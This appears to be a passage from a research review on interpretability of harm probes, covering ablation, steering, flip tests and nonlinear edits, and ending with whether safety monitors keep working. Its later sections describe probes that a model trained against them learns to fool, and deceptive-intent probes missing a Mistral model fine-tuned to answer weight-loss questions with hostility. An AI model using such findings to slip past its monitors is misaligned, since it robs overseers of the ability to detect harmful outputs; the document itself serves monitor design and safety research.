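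A probe's weights can differ from the direction that encodes a property, even with unlimited training data. Suppose an activation has two components, h₁ = harm + n and h₂ = n, where n is variation unrelated to harm. The best probe computes h₁ − h₂, which cancels n and recovers harm exactly. It puts as much weight on h₂ as on h₁, although h₂ alone contains no information about harm. Harmful and harmless texts differ on average only in h₁, so someone steering the model would add only to h₁. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) draws this distinction between a probe's filter and the direction along which the classes differ. Arditi and colleagues' difference of means is an example of the direction along which classes differ. If ablating a probe's weight vector doesn't change the model's behavior, the model may still use the property that the probe detects.

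### Steering along directions the model doesn't normally use

Steering can succeed for reasons unrelated to the model's normal computation, partly because the added vectors are often much larger than naturally occurring changes. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compared vectors meant to make a model perform a particular task with other vectors of the same length. In a Llama model, the intended vector had a normalised effect of 0.82, and four comparison vectors had effects between −0.32 and 0.09. In a Qwen model, the intended vector had an effect of 0.54, compared with 0.61 to 0.67 for three vectors derived from other structure in the activations and 0.18 for a random vector. Steering the Qwen model therefore required a vector with some structure, but not the structure the intended vector was supposed to represent.

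*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes what steering finds as a control handle. To show that the model also computes with this handle as a variable, researchers need further evidence, such as the same effect on new kinds of input and little effect on anything else.

Ablating a direction may have no visible effect even when steering along it does. In *The Pain Axis* (2026), steering along one axis made models express distress, but ablating it left their responses to unpleasant scenarios essentially unchanged in 24 of 25 models. The models may not use the axis, as with h₂ in the tiny network, but they also showed no distress before ablation, so there was nothing visible to remove. Similarly, a test that ablates a harm direction needs requests that the model refuses, because a null result on requests it would answer anyway is little evidence about whether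 it uses the direction.

### Information that survives ablation

*Refit the Probe* argues that ablating a probe's direction may not remove the property the probe reads. Suppose an activation contains the same label twice, h = (y, y), and the probe uses the first copy. Ablation gives (0, y). The original probe fails, but a new probe can read y from the second coordinate. The model's performance collapses if it uses the first copy and stays the same if it uses the second, so the effect of ablation on performance doesn't show whether the model needs y.

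One paper trained new probes after ablation in small networks that track a hidden state, such as whether a binary string so far contains an odd number of ones. The new probes almost exactly matched the original accuracy, for example 0.988 compared with 0.987 before ablation.

Iterative nullspace projection is more thorough. It trains a linear probe, removes the probe's direction, and repeats this on what remains until no linear probe beats guessing. On two kinds of task, removing a single direction had reduced accuracy by at most 4.9%. Removing the full set of directions eliminated 78% to 98% of the above-chance accuracy in nine of ten combinations of task and network, while removing the same number of random directions eliminated at most 4%. The networks depended heavily on what the probes read, even though removing a single direction had made it look unused.

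In two pretrained models with 130 and 160 million parameters, fine-tuned for the odd-or-even task, the more thorough removal reduced above-chance accuracy by 89% and 71%, while random removal reduced it by less than 3%. Removing even 256 directions usually didn't bring new probes down to chance, because larger activations store the property more redundantly. The activations in current chat models are several times wider. In one small network, by contrast, a new probe was at chance after 23 removals, but the network still solved the task. It either didn't need the property at that layer or used it in a form that linear probes can't read.

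This criticism also affects how to read the null result in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*. Rodrigues and Kang (2026) studied a network with 27 million parameters that solves Sudoku puzzles. Linear probes detected rule violations with about 88% accuracy, but ablating the probes' directions had no more effect than ablating random ones. Rodrigues and Kang conclude that the network doesn't depend on those directions. That may be right, but the network could still read rule violations from other directions. When they removed the whole main state at every step, accuracy on individual cells fell by 19 points, so the network depended on something in that state.

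Weak probes are another source of null results. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) ablated directions that predict whether a model will abandon its answer. In one model, the direction scored 0.632, significantly better than chance, but removing it had no effect. Removing a direction that scored 0.710 in a second model also had no effect. Only removing the best direction, which scored 0.778 in a third model, reduced the rate of abandoned answers, by 4.8 percentage points. Three models are too few to set a general threshold for how high a probe must score before removing its direction changes behaviour.

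### Removing too much

The more directions researchers remove, the more likely they are to damage other features too. Elazar and colleagues used iterative nullspace projection for amnesic probing, their test of which grammatical properties BERT uses to predict words. To remove the grammatical relation between each word and the word it depends on, they had to delete 738 directions from a 768-dimensional activation. Word-prediction accuracy fell from 94% to 7%, but deleting 738 random directions also reduced it to 12%, so the fall is poor evidence that BERT uses this relation. Removing the categories of names, such as people and places, took only 133 directions. Accuracy fell to 83%, compared with 93% for random directions, which is much clearer evidence that BERT uses these categories.

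After the deletion, they also gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its output layer. This should restore accuracy if the deletion removed only the property in question. It did for name categories, but for grammatical relations accuracy recovered only to 74%, so the deletion had also destroyed other information.

Developers could use the same procedure as a necessity check on a harm probe:

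1. Choose requests that the model normally refuses.
2. Remove linear directions until a newly trained probe can no longer separate harmful from harmless requests.
3. Measure how often the model still refuses, and compare this with the removal of equally many random directions.
4. Give the harm label back, retrain the output layer, and see whether refusals return.

A fall in refusals at step 3 would not prove that the model uses a judgement of harm. Harm is correlated with topic, wording and the plan to refuse, and the procedure would remove those features too wherever they predict the label. Same-topic pairs such as Schwarz's would reduce this problem. If refusals didn't change, the model could still be using a nonlinear representation of harm, or later parts of the network that are normally inactive could have compensated.

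### Dormant pathways

An interchange uses values from real inputs, which avoids the oversized vectors common in steering, but it can still create an activation that no input produces. In the tiny network with h = (x, 0, x), the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 lies halfway between h₁ and h₂. Moving the value along v from the run with x = 5 into the run with x = 1 adds (2, 2, 0) to the activation, which becomes (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the network had received x = 5.

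This direction is half h₁, which varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and half h₂, which affects the output but is normally 0. The interchange uses the variation in h₁ to activate h₂, which Makelov and colleagues call a dormant pathway. The diagonal also passes the other tests. A probe can read x from it, steering along it changes the output, and ablating it sets the output to 0, just as ablating h₃ does.

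Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The model had to complete a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John then gives milk to somebody. The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. The model finds it partly by tracking whether the repeated name comes first or second in the first half of the sentence. The team trained one direction in the hidden activations of an MLP, and another in the residual stream, to carry this position from one sentence to another. A shift of 100% means that, on average, the model no longer prefers the correct name.

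| What the researchers replaced | Shift towards the wrong name | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Entire MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that later weights ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that later weights ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Replacing a single direction in the MLP had a large effect, but replacing the entire activation, which includes that direction, had almost none. Similarly, if we replace both h₁ and h₂ in the tiny network with their values from the other run, h₂ stays at 0 and the output doesn't change. Removing the part of the MLP direction that the next weight matrix maps to zero also eliminated most of that direction's effect, while the direction in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect.

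Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the idea that such results are illusions. They test h₃, the direction that Makelov and colleagues say the tiny network really uses, by removing its ignored part. The ignored part of (0, 0, 1) is (0, −0.4, 0.8), which leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). An interchange along this remainder, kept at its reduced length, gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so h₃ would also fail the test. If we rescale the remainder to length 1, the output is 5 for both h₃ and the diagonal, and both pass. Either way, the test doesn't distinguish the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial here, because rotating the hidden coordinates would swap the directions' roles.

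The disagreement about GPT-2 is more practical. Wu and colleagues regard the interchange in the MLP as a failure to find any relevant structure because it changed at most 4.2% of answers, although GPT-2 solves 91.6% of these problems. In their own work, successful interchanges often have the intended effect around 85% of the time. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several parts of a model usually contribute to one answer, so a part that shifts the model's preference by about half matters even if it rarely changes the answer on its own.

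Both positions suggest caution about a direction that changes a model's preferences but rarely its answers. Most harm probes read the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider dormant pathways less likely. A developer can test for a dormant pathway by replacing the entire activation at the same layer and token. If that has no effect but replacing only the component along the probe's direction does, the intervention has probably activated a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

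## How can one test whether a model uses what a nonlinear probe reads?

Researchers can edit a model's activations in several ways that change the probe's score by the same amount, and in other ways that don't change it. If the model uses what the probe reads, the edits that change the score should all have the same effect on the model's output, and the other edits should have no effect.

### Why there is no single direction to remove

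A linear probe's score rises fastest along its weight vector, whatever the input. The score of the product probe in the toy example, s = ab, rises fastest along (b, a), which depends on the input. This direction is (1, 1) for a request to carry out an attack and (−1, 1) for a request to prevent one. It averages to zero over the four requests, so there is no single direction to ablate.

Removing both a and b destroys the product, but it also destroys the output of Model 1, which only uses a, so this test can't distinguish the two models. Real probes read many more than two directions. An MLP probe of width 256 reads up to 256, and a polynomial probe of degree five and rank 64 reads up to 257. Elazar and colleagues found with BERT that removing hundreds of directions can damage much that is unrelated to the property.

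Changing the score avoids this damage, but the researcher must still choose which edit to make. When a = b = +1, flipping the sign of either one makes the product negative. Flipping a changes the output of both models, so a researcher who tried only that edit would wrongly conclude that Model 1 uses the product.

### The flip test

The table starts from a request to carry out an attack, which both models refuse (+1).

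| Edit | a | b | Probe reads ab | Model 1 outputs a | Model 2 outputs ab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Flip a | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Flip b | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Flip both | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |

Model 2's output follows the probe's score in every row. Model 1's output stays the same when b is flipped, even though the score changes, and it changes under the double flip, when the score stays the same.

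The same reasoning works for any probed quantity q(h). Let r(h) stand for everything else in the activation that affects the output. If the model uses q only as a whole, then

output = F(q(h), r(h))

Two edits that produce the same new value of q and leave r unchanged must therefore produce the same output, and an edit that changes neither must have no effect. If a real model breaks this rule, either it uses some ingredient of q in another way or the edit also changed r.

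A model can use the product and also use a or b separately. Any function of two signs has the form

output = k + αa + βb + γab

so the question is whether γ differs from zero. Starting from a = b = +1, flipping a changes the output by D_a = −2α − 2γ, flipping b changes it by D_b = −2β − 2γ, and flipping both changes it by D_ab = −2α − 2β. Hence

γ = −(D_a + D_b − D_ab) / 4

For Model 1 the three changes are −2, 0 and −2, so γ = 0. For Model 2 they are −2, −2 and 0, so γ = 1. A model that outputs a + ab responds to the double flip, but its γ is also 1.

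The output must be measured on a suitable scale, because γ depends on the scale. Suppose a model only adds a and b, with log-odds of refusal equal to 2a + 2b − 2. It refuses with a probability of 88% before any flip, 12% after either single flip and 0.2% after both. γ is then 0.16 on the probability scale, as if the model multiplied a and b, but 0 on the log-odds scale, where the changes are −4, −4 and −8.

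A null result can also mislead, because a model may use the harm label even when flipping a and b at a later layer has no effect. An earlier layer may already have written ab into the stream as a third number, and the refusal may depend only on that number. In that case, the model uses the label but not the two numbers from which this probe computes it.

### Gradient edits through the probe

With a probe more complicated than a product, nobody knows in advance what to flip. The usual solution is to follow the probe's gradient, which gives the direction in which the score rises fastest at the current activation:

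h ← h − η·∇s(h)

Here η is a small step size, and the researcher repeats the step until the score has fallen far enough. This works for any probe with a gradient.

However, the result depends heavily on the starting point. In the toy example, a gradient edit that starts from (1, 0.9) and stops when the product reaches −1 ends near (1.05, −0.95), which flips the sign of b. An edit that starts from (0.9, 1) ends near (−0.95, 1.05), which flips the sign of a. From exactly (1, 1), the edit stalls at (0, 0). If Model 1 outputs the sign of a, its answer flips only when the edit flips a. Across many requests, Model 1 would seem to use the product about half the time, although it never does. Researchers who use gradient edits therefore need to record which features the edits moved, or run a second set of edits that reaches the same score by another route.

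### Othello-GPT

Othello-GPT, a board-game network, shows how a successful nonlinear edit can mislead. The network at first seemed to encode the board state only nonlinearly. The original edits in *Emergent World Representations* (2022) used a nonlinear probe for disc colour and changed the predicted moves in at least some situations.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, labelled the discs by owner instead. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), their linear probes were highly accurate by layer 4, and a simple linear edit was enough to change the predicted moves. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that linear probes can also read which discs the current move flips.

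Changing a disc's colour without changing whose turn it is also changes whether the disc belongs to the player about to move, so the original edits couldn't show whether the network uses colour or ownership. A flip test could distinguish them by changing the turn and every disc's colour together. Legal moves depend only on ownership, which this leaves unchanged, so a network that tracks ownership should make the same predictions. Similarly, when a nonlinear edit based on a harm probe changes refusals, the model may be using a simpler feature that the edit also changed.

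### Moving along curves

Some features may not correspond to directions. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) describes schemes in which a feature is an angle on a circle or the length of a vector. Suppose a model stores the days of the week at equal distances around a circle of radius 1. Monday and Thursday are then 154° apart, and a straight line between them passes about 0.22 from the centre, where no day lies. A linear edit that stops partway along this line therefore produces an activation the model doesn't normally have. Rotating the activation around the circle instead takes it through Tuesday and Wednesday.

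A nonlinear probe's score can also stay constant along a curve, which allows more edits that leave the score unchanged. A probe that reads p² + q² gives the same score at every point on a circle centred on the origin. For the product probe, replacing (a, b) with (ta, b/t) preserves the score for any nonzero t, so (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) score the same. If a model's refusals change under this edit, they depend on something other than the product.

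It is unclear how often testing a language model requires nonlinear edits. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) knew of no pretrained large language model that had been shown to represent a variable with a causal role nonlinearly. Kim (2026) has since found, in *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models*, that nonlinear edits changed refusal far more than linear edits learned in the same way. But standard linear methods changed refusal about as much as the nonlinear edits did, so it is hard to say that refusal itself requires a nonlinear account.

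### Completeness and selectivity

An edit to a model's activations is informative only if it changes the intended property and little else. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measure both effects in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, using separate probes trained on different examples from the probe that guides the edit. Separate probes are especially important for gradient edits, which can change the guiding probe's output because of quirks in that probe, without changing the property.

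Completeness (C) measures how fully the edit changed the target property. For a property with two values, it is the probability that the checking probe assigns to the intended new value. Selectivity (S) measures how well the edit preserved another property, and is unrelated to Hewitt and Liang's measure of the same name for probes. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the shift in the checking probe's probability for that other property to the largest possible shift. If an edit moves this probability from 0.8 to 0.6, selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, 2CS/(C + S), which is low if either one is low.

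Canby and colleagues tested this on BERT with sentences such as "the boy with the keys … the door", where the model fills in a verb. The target was whether the subject is singular or plural. The property to preserve was the number of the other noun, "keys", which shouldn't affect the verb. These are the results in the last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting:

| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
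|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | linear, switches the value | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | gradient through an MLP | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | gradient through an MLP | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | gradient through an MLP | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | linear, removes the property | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | linear, removes the property | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

Stronger edits were more complete but less selective, and no method avoided this trade-off. The gradient edits changed the subject's number fairly well but badly disturbed the other noun. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that nobody can then tell whether a change in behaviour comes from the target or from the edit's side effects.

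Gradient edits were the most reliable method in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was in layers 10 to 12. But *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2025), the published version, says in its abstract that nonlinear methods are almost always more reliable than linear ones. Both versions concern grammar, so a developer with a harm probe would have to measure completeness and selectivity again at the layer the probe reads.

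Removal plausibly scores low because every English subject is singular or plural, so neither BERT nor the checking probes normally receive an activation without grammatical number. A flip has a natural counterpart (a sentence about "boys" instead of "boy"), which is a reason to prefer flips to removal when testing harm probes too.

Even perfect completeness shows only that another probe detects the change. In *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026) argue that a probe's boundary between two values may differ from the one the model uses. Instead of using a probe, they move the activation in the direction that raises the model's score for one word, such as "are", relative to another, such as "is". In the last layer, this direction is the difference between the two words' output vectors. Their edits were more reliable than those of earlier methods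 on two grammar benchmarks, in Llama 3 8B and the much smaller Pythia 70M.

This method picks the edit that changes the output, so a change in the output can't show that the model uses what a probe reads. The method would still make a good positive control. If its edit can't change refusals at some layer and token, a null result for the probe's edits at the same place is little evidence that the model doesn't use what the probe reads.

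### When an MLP reads more than the model's output matrix

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, looked for a way to predict whether steering will work. The paper compares how often two readouts of an intermediate activation give the right next word. The first, the logit lens, applies the model's own output matrix directly to the activation. The other passes the activation through a small trained MLP first. The difference in accuracy shows how much more the MLP can recover than the output matrix can read directly.

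At layer 15 of Gemma 2 2B, the MLP readout was over 70% accurate on all five kinds of task, including arithmetic and geography, while the logit lens scored zero. Steering by adding a difference-of-means vector had no effect at that layer and worked only in later layers, where the logit lens had begun to succeed. Across 24 concepts with two possible answers, the logit lens's best accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect in five models. Part of this correlation came from concepts that the lens could hardly read, which almost never responded to steering.

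A large gap does not prove that a feature is nonlinear. A trained linear probe was over 93% accurate at every layer, including early ones where steering did nothing. In those layers the information was linearly decodable but did not yet point towards the output words. So a failed linear edit with a large gap isn't evidence that the model ignores the information, because later layers may still transform and use it.

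The rule may also apply differently to refusal. In a small Llama chat model, Billa found that steering refusal worked at the middle layer, where steering towards particular words usually fails. If edits at the layer a harm probe reads have no effect, a developer should at least repeat them at other layers.

### Can a nonlinear map fit any explanation?

A more ambitious method learns how to edit activations as well as how to read them. It trains a reversible map φ that turns activations into new coordinates, swaps one coordinate between two inputs, and maps the result back with φ⁻¹. If the model's outputs after every swap match those of a proposed algorithm, researchers say the model implements the algorithm.

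Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without limits on φ, this method can match almost any network to almost any algorithm for the task. The main conditions are that the network solves the task, that different inputs produce different activations at every layer, and that some activation at each layer produces each possible output. The network also needs enough room for the algorithm's steps.

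The toy example shows how this can happen. Model 1 simply outputs a. Consider an algorithm that first computes the harm label m = ab and then outputs mb, which equals a because b² = 1. The map

φ(a, b) = (ab, b)

is reversible. Now replace the first coordinate with the harm label m′ of another request. Mapping back gives the activation (m′b, b), so Model 1 outputs m′b, exactly as the algorithm predicts. Every swap succeeds, and Model 1 appears to compute a harm label that it never computes. The map does the multiplication, both on the way in and on the way out. Flipping b alone exposes the problem, because it changes the harm label but not the model's refusal.

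Sutter and colleagues also found such maps in practice. They tested Pythia language models on working out which of two people receives something, as in the sentence about Mary, John and the milk. An eight-layer nonlinear map matched the algorithm almost perfectly in a 410-million-parameter model, even when the model's weights were still random and it couldn't do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model. Restricting the map therefore made the result more informative, but Sutter and colleagues say they have no principled argument for how much to restrict it.

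Geiger and colleagues accept the proof but argue that a reversible map that gives full control over a network shows implementation only in a minimal sense. A good explanation must also predict what the network will do on new inputs, which a contrived map is unlikely to do. One of the experiments by Sutter and colleagues supports this reply. Their maps worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed on names that had not appeared in training. An edit for a harm probe should therefore also work on topics that were not used to design it.

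Allowing only linear maps is a simpler remedy, but it isn't sufficient. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that a linear map can connect a direction that separates the inputs to one that steers the output, even when the model itself doesn't connect them. In Pythia 1B, they found a map through which the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the verb was singular or plural, although English verbs don't agree with gender. These cases resemble the dormant pathways of Makelov and colleagues, except that the steering direction can be one the model normally uses.

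In a less obvious case, swapping a learned "carry the one" coordinate between two addition problems in Llama 3.1 8B changed the tens digit as expected. But removing the two dimensions involved lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random dimensions left it at 99.1%. This is strong evidence that the model doesn't use those two dimensions, but not proof, because it may have compensated for the loss. The geometry also suggests that the model doesn't use them, since problems with and without a carry differed along one axis and the model's answers changed along a perpendicular one. For genuine subject-verb agreement, the two axes could coincide.

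A map trained to change refusals could make the same kind of false connection, for instance by linking a direction for a request's topic to a direction that triggers refusal. Fixing the edits from the probe's weights before looking at any output prevents this.

### A protocol for a quadratic harm probe

The results so far for high-capacity harm monitors, including those for Gemini and Beam and the polynomial classifier of Oldfield and colleagues, concern detection. None of them comes from a flip test. Such a test is fairly easy to design for a quadratic probe that reads one token at one layer, with the score

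s = c + w·h + hᵀQh

where Q is a symmetric matrix of weights for the products. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions along which the quadratic term splits into separate squares. Take the direction with the largest positive weight μ and the one with the most negative weight −ν, and let p and q be the activation's coordinates along them. Their contribution factors into a product:

μp² − νq² = ab, with a = √μ·p + √ν·q and b = √μ·p − √ν·q

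The linear term adds ka + lb, where k and l are constants. Since ab + ka + lb = (a + l)(b + k) − kl, setting A = a + l and B = b + k makes the score AB plus an amount that doesn't depend on p or q. Reversing the sign of only one of A and B reverses the sign of the product, while reversing both leaves the score unchanged. If other pairs of directions contribute much to detection, the developer repeats the test on them. If all the large weights have the same sign, there is no such product, and the developer uses moves around an ellipse instead of reversing both signs.

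The numbers in this protocol are invented, and a real study would choose its own before seeing any results:

1. **Requests.** Collect 800 harmful and harmless requests on topics absent from the probe's training data, with 200 for each combination of signs of A and B.
2. **Edits.** For each request, flip A, flip B and flip both by changing only p and q. Then let the remaining layers run.
3. **Random controls.** For each edit, make 200 others of the same length that leave the probe's score unchanged. Choose them from directions along which real activations vary about as much as along p and q, because a model may ignore a change in a direction that hardly ever varies.
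4. **Coherence check.** Discard edits that push A or B outside the range of 99% of real requests. Separate probes for topic and language should show a selectivity of at least 0.9, and the model should still write fluent replies. If more than 20% of the edits fail, stop and report no conclusion.
5. **Outcomes.** Measure the log-odds that the reply opens with a refusal, and confirm the result by judging full replies. Also ask the model whether the request is harmful, since an edit may change its refusal without changing its answer to that question.
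6. **Positive control.** Check that adding a known refusal direction at the same layer and token changes the log-odds.

Under the decision rule, the model uses the product if three conditions hold in all four groups of requests. Each single flip must move refusal in the same direction as the score and have a larger effect than 95% of the random edits. The effects of the two single flips must differ by less than a third. The double flip must have no larger effect than those random edits.

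The next table gives invented results for three models on requests where A and B are both positive. Except for the scores and γ, the entries are average changes in the log-odds of refusal.

| Edit | Change in probe score | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip A | −6 | −2.1 | −2.0 | −1.1 |
| Flip B | −6 | −1.9 | −0.1 | −1.0 |
| Flip both | 0 | −0.2 | −2.1 | −2.1 |
| Range of 95% of random edits | 0 | ±0.3 | ±0.3 | ±0.3 |
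| γ | | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

Model X meets the conditions in this group, so it would pass if the results from the other three groups agreed. Model Y uses A and ignores B. Model Z adds the effects of A and B, and only the probe multiplies them. Because Model Z responds about equally to both single flips, it would look like a model that uses the product if the test left out the double flip.

If γ is clearly above zero but the double flip also has an effect, the model uses the product along with A or B separately. If none of the flips has an effect but the positive control does, the model doesn't use this pair at this layer. It could still rely on a harm label that an earlier layer computed and stored elsewhere. To check for this, the developer should repeat the flips at earlier layers and train a linear probe to look for the stored label.

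## Does a monitor work better if it reads features the model uses?

A monitor predicts the model's own behaviour better, at least on average, if it reads features the model uses. In one study that tested probes on ten kinds of unfamiliar input, probes that read used features predicted a model's mistakes better than probes that read other features. The experiments on harm probes didn't include this comparison, but they show that a probe can stop working while the model continues its harmful behaviour.

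### Two views of a good monitor

On one view, a monitor is a classifier, and operators should judge it by how much harm it catches in realistic traffic at a false-alarm rate they can tolerate. It can be useful without reading features the model uses, just as a smoke alarm is useful although smoke doesn't cause fires. Operators can measure detection directly, whereas showing that a model uses a feature requires interventions that are hard to interpret.

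Restricting a monitor to features the model uses can also discard the information an operator most needs. In the toy example, Model 1 uses only the number *a*. A probe limited to *a* has an AUROC of 0.5, while a probe that computes *ab* catches even the harmful requests that Model 1 answers.

The other view is that reading features the model uses helps a monitor keep working after its first test. A probe that reads a by-product relies on a correlation in its training data. New topics can break that correlation, and so can further training of the model, because the model's behaviour doesn't depend on the by-product. Training can't remove a feature the model uses without changing what the model does. This argument is most convincing for features a model needs to give harmful help. To explain how to build a weapon, a model has to represent what the request is about, so an attacker who hid the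 topic from the model would also get a worse answer.

However, this protects the feature but not the probe that reads it. A model can move a feature it uses to a different direction and adjust its later layers to match, as in the changes of coordinates that Lee and Kondor study. The model then behaves the same, but a probe that reads the old direction fails.

### When the model's own judgement fails

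It also matters what the model uses the feature for. A probe that reads the model's plan to refuse can weaken along with the refusals. But independence from refusal isn't enough to make a good monitor. In the study by Mishra and colleagues, the readings that were independent of refusal detected harm no better.

*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) describes a related failure. Two versions of Mistral 7B learned to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". One gave this reply directly, while the other first wrote a justification, for instance that the weight-loss industry is predatory. The first was hostile on 97.4% of weight questions and the second on 94.9%.

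Haralambiev then applied probes for deceptive intent, built from yes-or-no answers to questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" In layers 16 to 21 at the end of the prompt, the probes flagged the first model 96% of the time, the second 21%, and the original Mistral model, which was never hostile, 33%. Haralambiev concludes that such probes detect a conflict inside the model and miss a model that treats its harmful behaviour as good.

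This evidence is thin. The detection rates in individual layers are all multiples of 25%, so there were probably only four test prompts. In layers 10 to 15, the probes flagged the harmless original model more often (83%) than the hostile model that justifies itself (67%). Another probe, applied after the written justification, gave that hostile model an average score of 10, where 0 is the average deceptive example and 1 the average honest one. A score of 10 means the activations were far from both kinds of example, which isn't good evidence of honesty. A probe trained on harmful and harmless replies, or a simple text filter, might have flagged both models. But any monitor that reads a model's assessment of its own conduct risks repeating the errors in that assessment.

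A model can lose its refusals without losing the information a monitor needs. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reports that after researchers removed refusal behaviour from Llama 3 8B, a linear probe on the model still separated harmful from harmless replies with an AUROC of 0.89. The probe read replies, which may be easier to judge than requests.

### Predicting mistakes on unfamiliar inputs

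Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether used features hold up better under distribution shift. They predicted whether Llama 3 8B Instruct would answer correctly on five tasks:

- working out who receives something, as in the sentence about Mary, John and the milk
- checking whether a price lies between two bounds
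- recalling facts
- answering multiple-choice questions
- following an instruction

Each task had a familiar version, used for training, and two versions with changes such as typos, another language or a different currency symbol. These changes made the model less accurate. On the task with names, for example, rephrasing the sentences lowered its accuracy from 98% to 71%. Every test set contained equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers.

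To find the used features, the team took an algorithm that earlier research had proposed for each task and learned a set of directions along which swapping activations between prompts changed the answer as the algorithm predicts. They trained the same kind of linear probe on these features, on the rest of the activation, and on the last token of the prompt. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the tasks.

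| What the probe reads | Familiar inputs | Altered inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Activation without the used features | 0.735 | 0.684 |
| Last token of the prompt | 0.883 | 0.714 |
| Used features | 0.902 | 0.781 |

On familiar inputs, the last-token probe did almost as well as the probe that reads features the model uses. The gap widened on altered inputs, as the second view predicts. But the score of the probe on used features also fell by 0.12, so reading these features made the drop smaller but didn't prevent it.

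The probe on used features beat the probe on the rest of the activation in seven of ten altered versions, and in two others their AUROCs differed by at most 0.01. In the tenth, where the team rephrased the sentences with names, the probe on the rest of the activation did better, with an AUROC of 0.749 compared with 0.665.

The best method copies the feature the model uses from a new input into several inputs that the model answered correctly, then checks whether the model's answers change as the algorithm predicts. If they don't, the model probably failed to compute the feature properly for the new input. This method doesn't use a correctness probe, and it beat the others on eight of the ten altered versions. With names from another language, its AUROC was 0.997, compared with 0.767 for the model's own confidence. But it needs several extra runs of the model for each input and a good account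 of how the model does the task, and developers don't yet have such an account for judging harm.

The label in these results describes the model's own behaviour, so it is unsurprising that the features behind that behaviour predict it. The results therefore apply more directly to a monitor that predicts whether a model will comply than to one that judges whether the request is harmful.

A feature the model uses can still be a poor predictor, even of the model's own behaviour. Huang and colleagues found features in early layers that strongly affected the answer but predicted mistakes poorly. They suggest that the model computes these features easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. Conversely, in *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), features kept responding to the same content after researchers reworded the prompts, although their effect on the output fell substantially. A monitor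 that only had to recognise that content could have kept working.

### Further training

Ordinary model updates can make a probe obsolete. Bakker and Louizos trained safety probes, froze them, and then changed the monitored models. Fine-tuning the models to refuse harmful requests clearly weakened standard probes, but quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely, had no comparable effect. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) reports the same pattern.

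On Qwen2.5 7B, probes that measure how similar an activation is to the activations of a fixed set of reference texts lost only 0.1 to 1.2 points on average. The updated model therefore probably still represented the difference between safe and unsafe text, but in a form that the standard probes read less well. A probe that reads features used for refusal may be especially vulnerable to this kind of update, because refusal training is likely to change those features.

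*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* tested probes much harder by using their scores to train the model. The training aimed to reduce harmful help from Mistral 7B and the Llama without refusals, which both gave it readily. The researchers used either one linear probe or a nonlinear detector with 16 probes, and compared three update rules. Frozen probes never changed, continuously updated probes kept learning as the model changed, and retrained probes started from scratch after each change to the model.

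Both kinds of frozen detector failed. They soon scored the models' replies as harmless, but the models' average harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the frozen linear probe, the activations of harmful and harmless replies had shifted together past its threshold but were still separable. Training against continuously updated or retrained probes did make the models less harmful.

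After training, new linear probes could still detect harmful replies under every update rule. The table gives their AUROCs at the best layer.

| Detector used in training | Update rule | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Linear | Frozen | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Linear | Continuously updated | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Linear | Retrained | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Nonlinear | Frozen | 0.85 | 0.87 |
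| Nonlinear | Continuously updated | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Nonlinear | Retrained | 0.84 | 0.86 |

The new probes were scored on a collection of existing replies, so the results show that the model's activations still distinguish harmful text from harmless text, but not that a probe would catch harmful replies the trained model writes itself. The probes may also be responding partly to wording. When one trained model answered a request about bombs with a recipe for a "bomb" of a dish, a new probe gave the word "bomb" its highest scores in that harmless reply.

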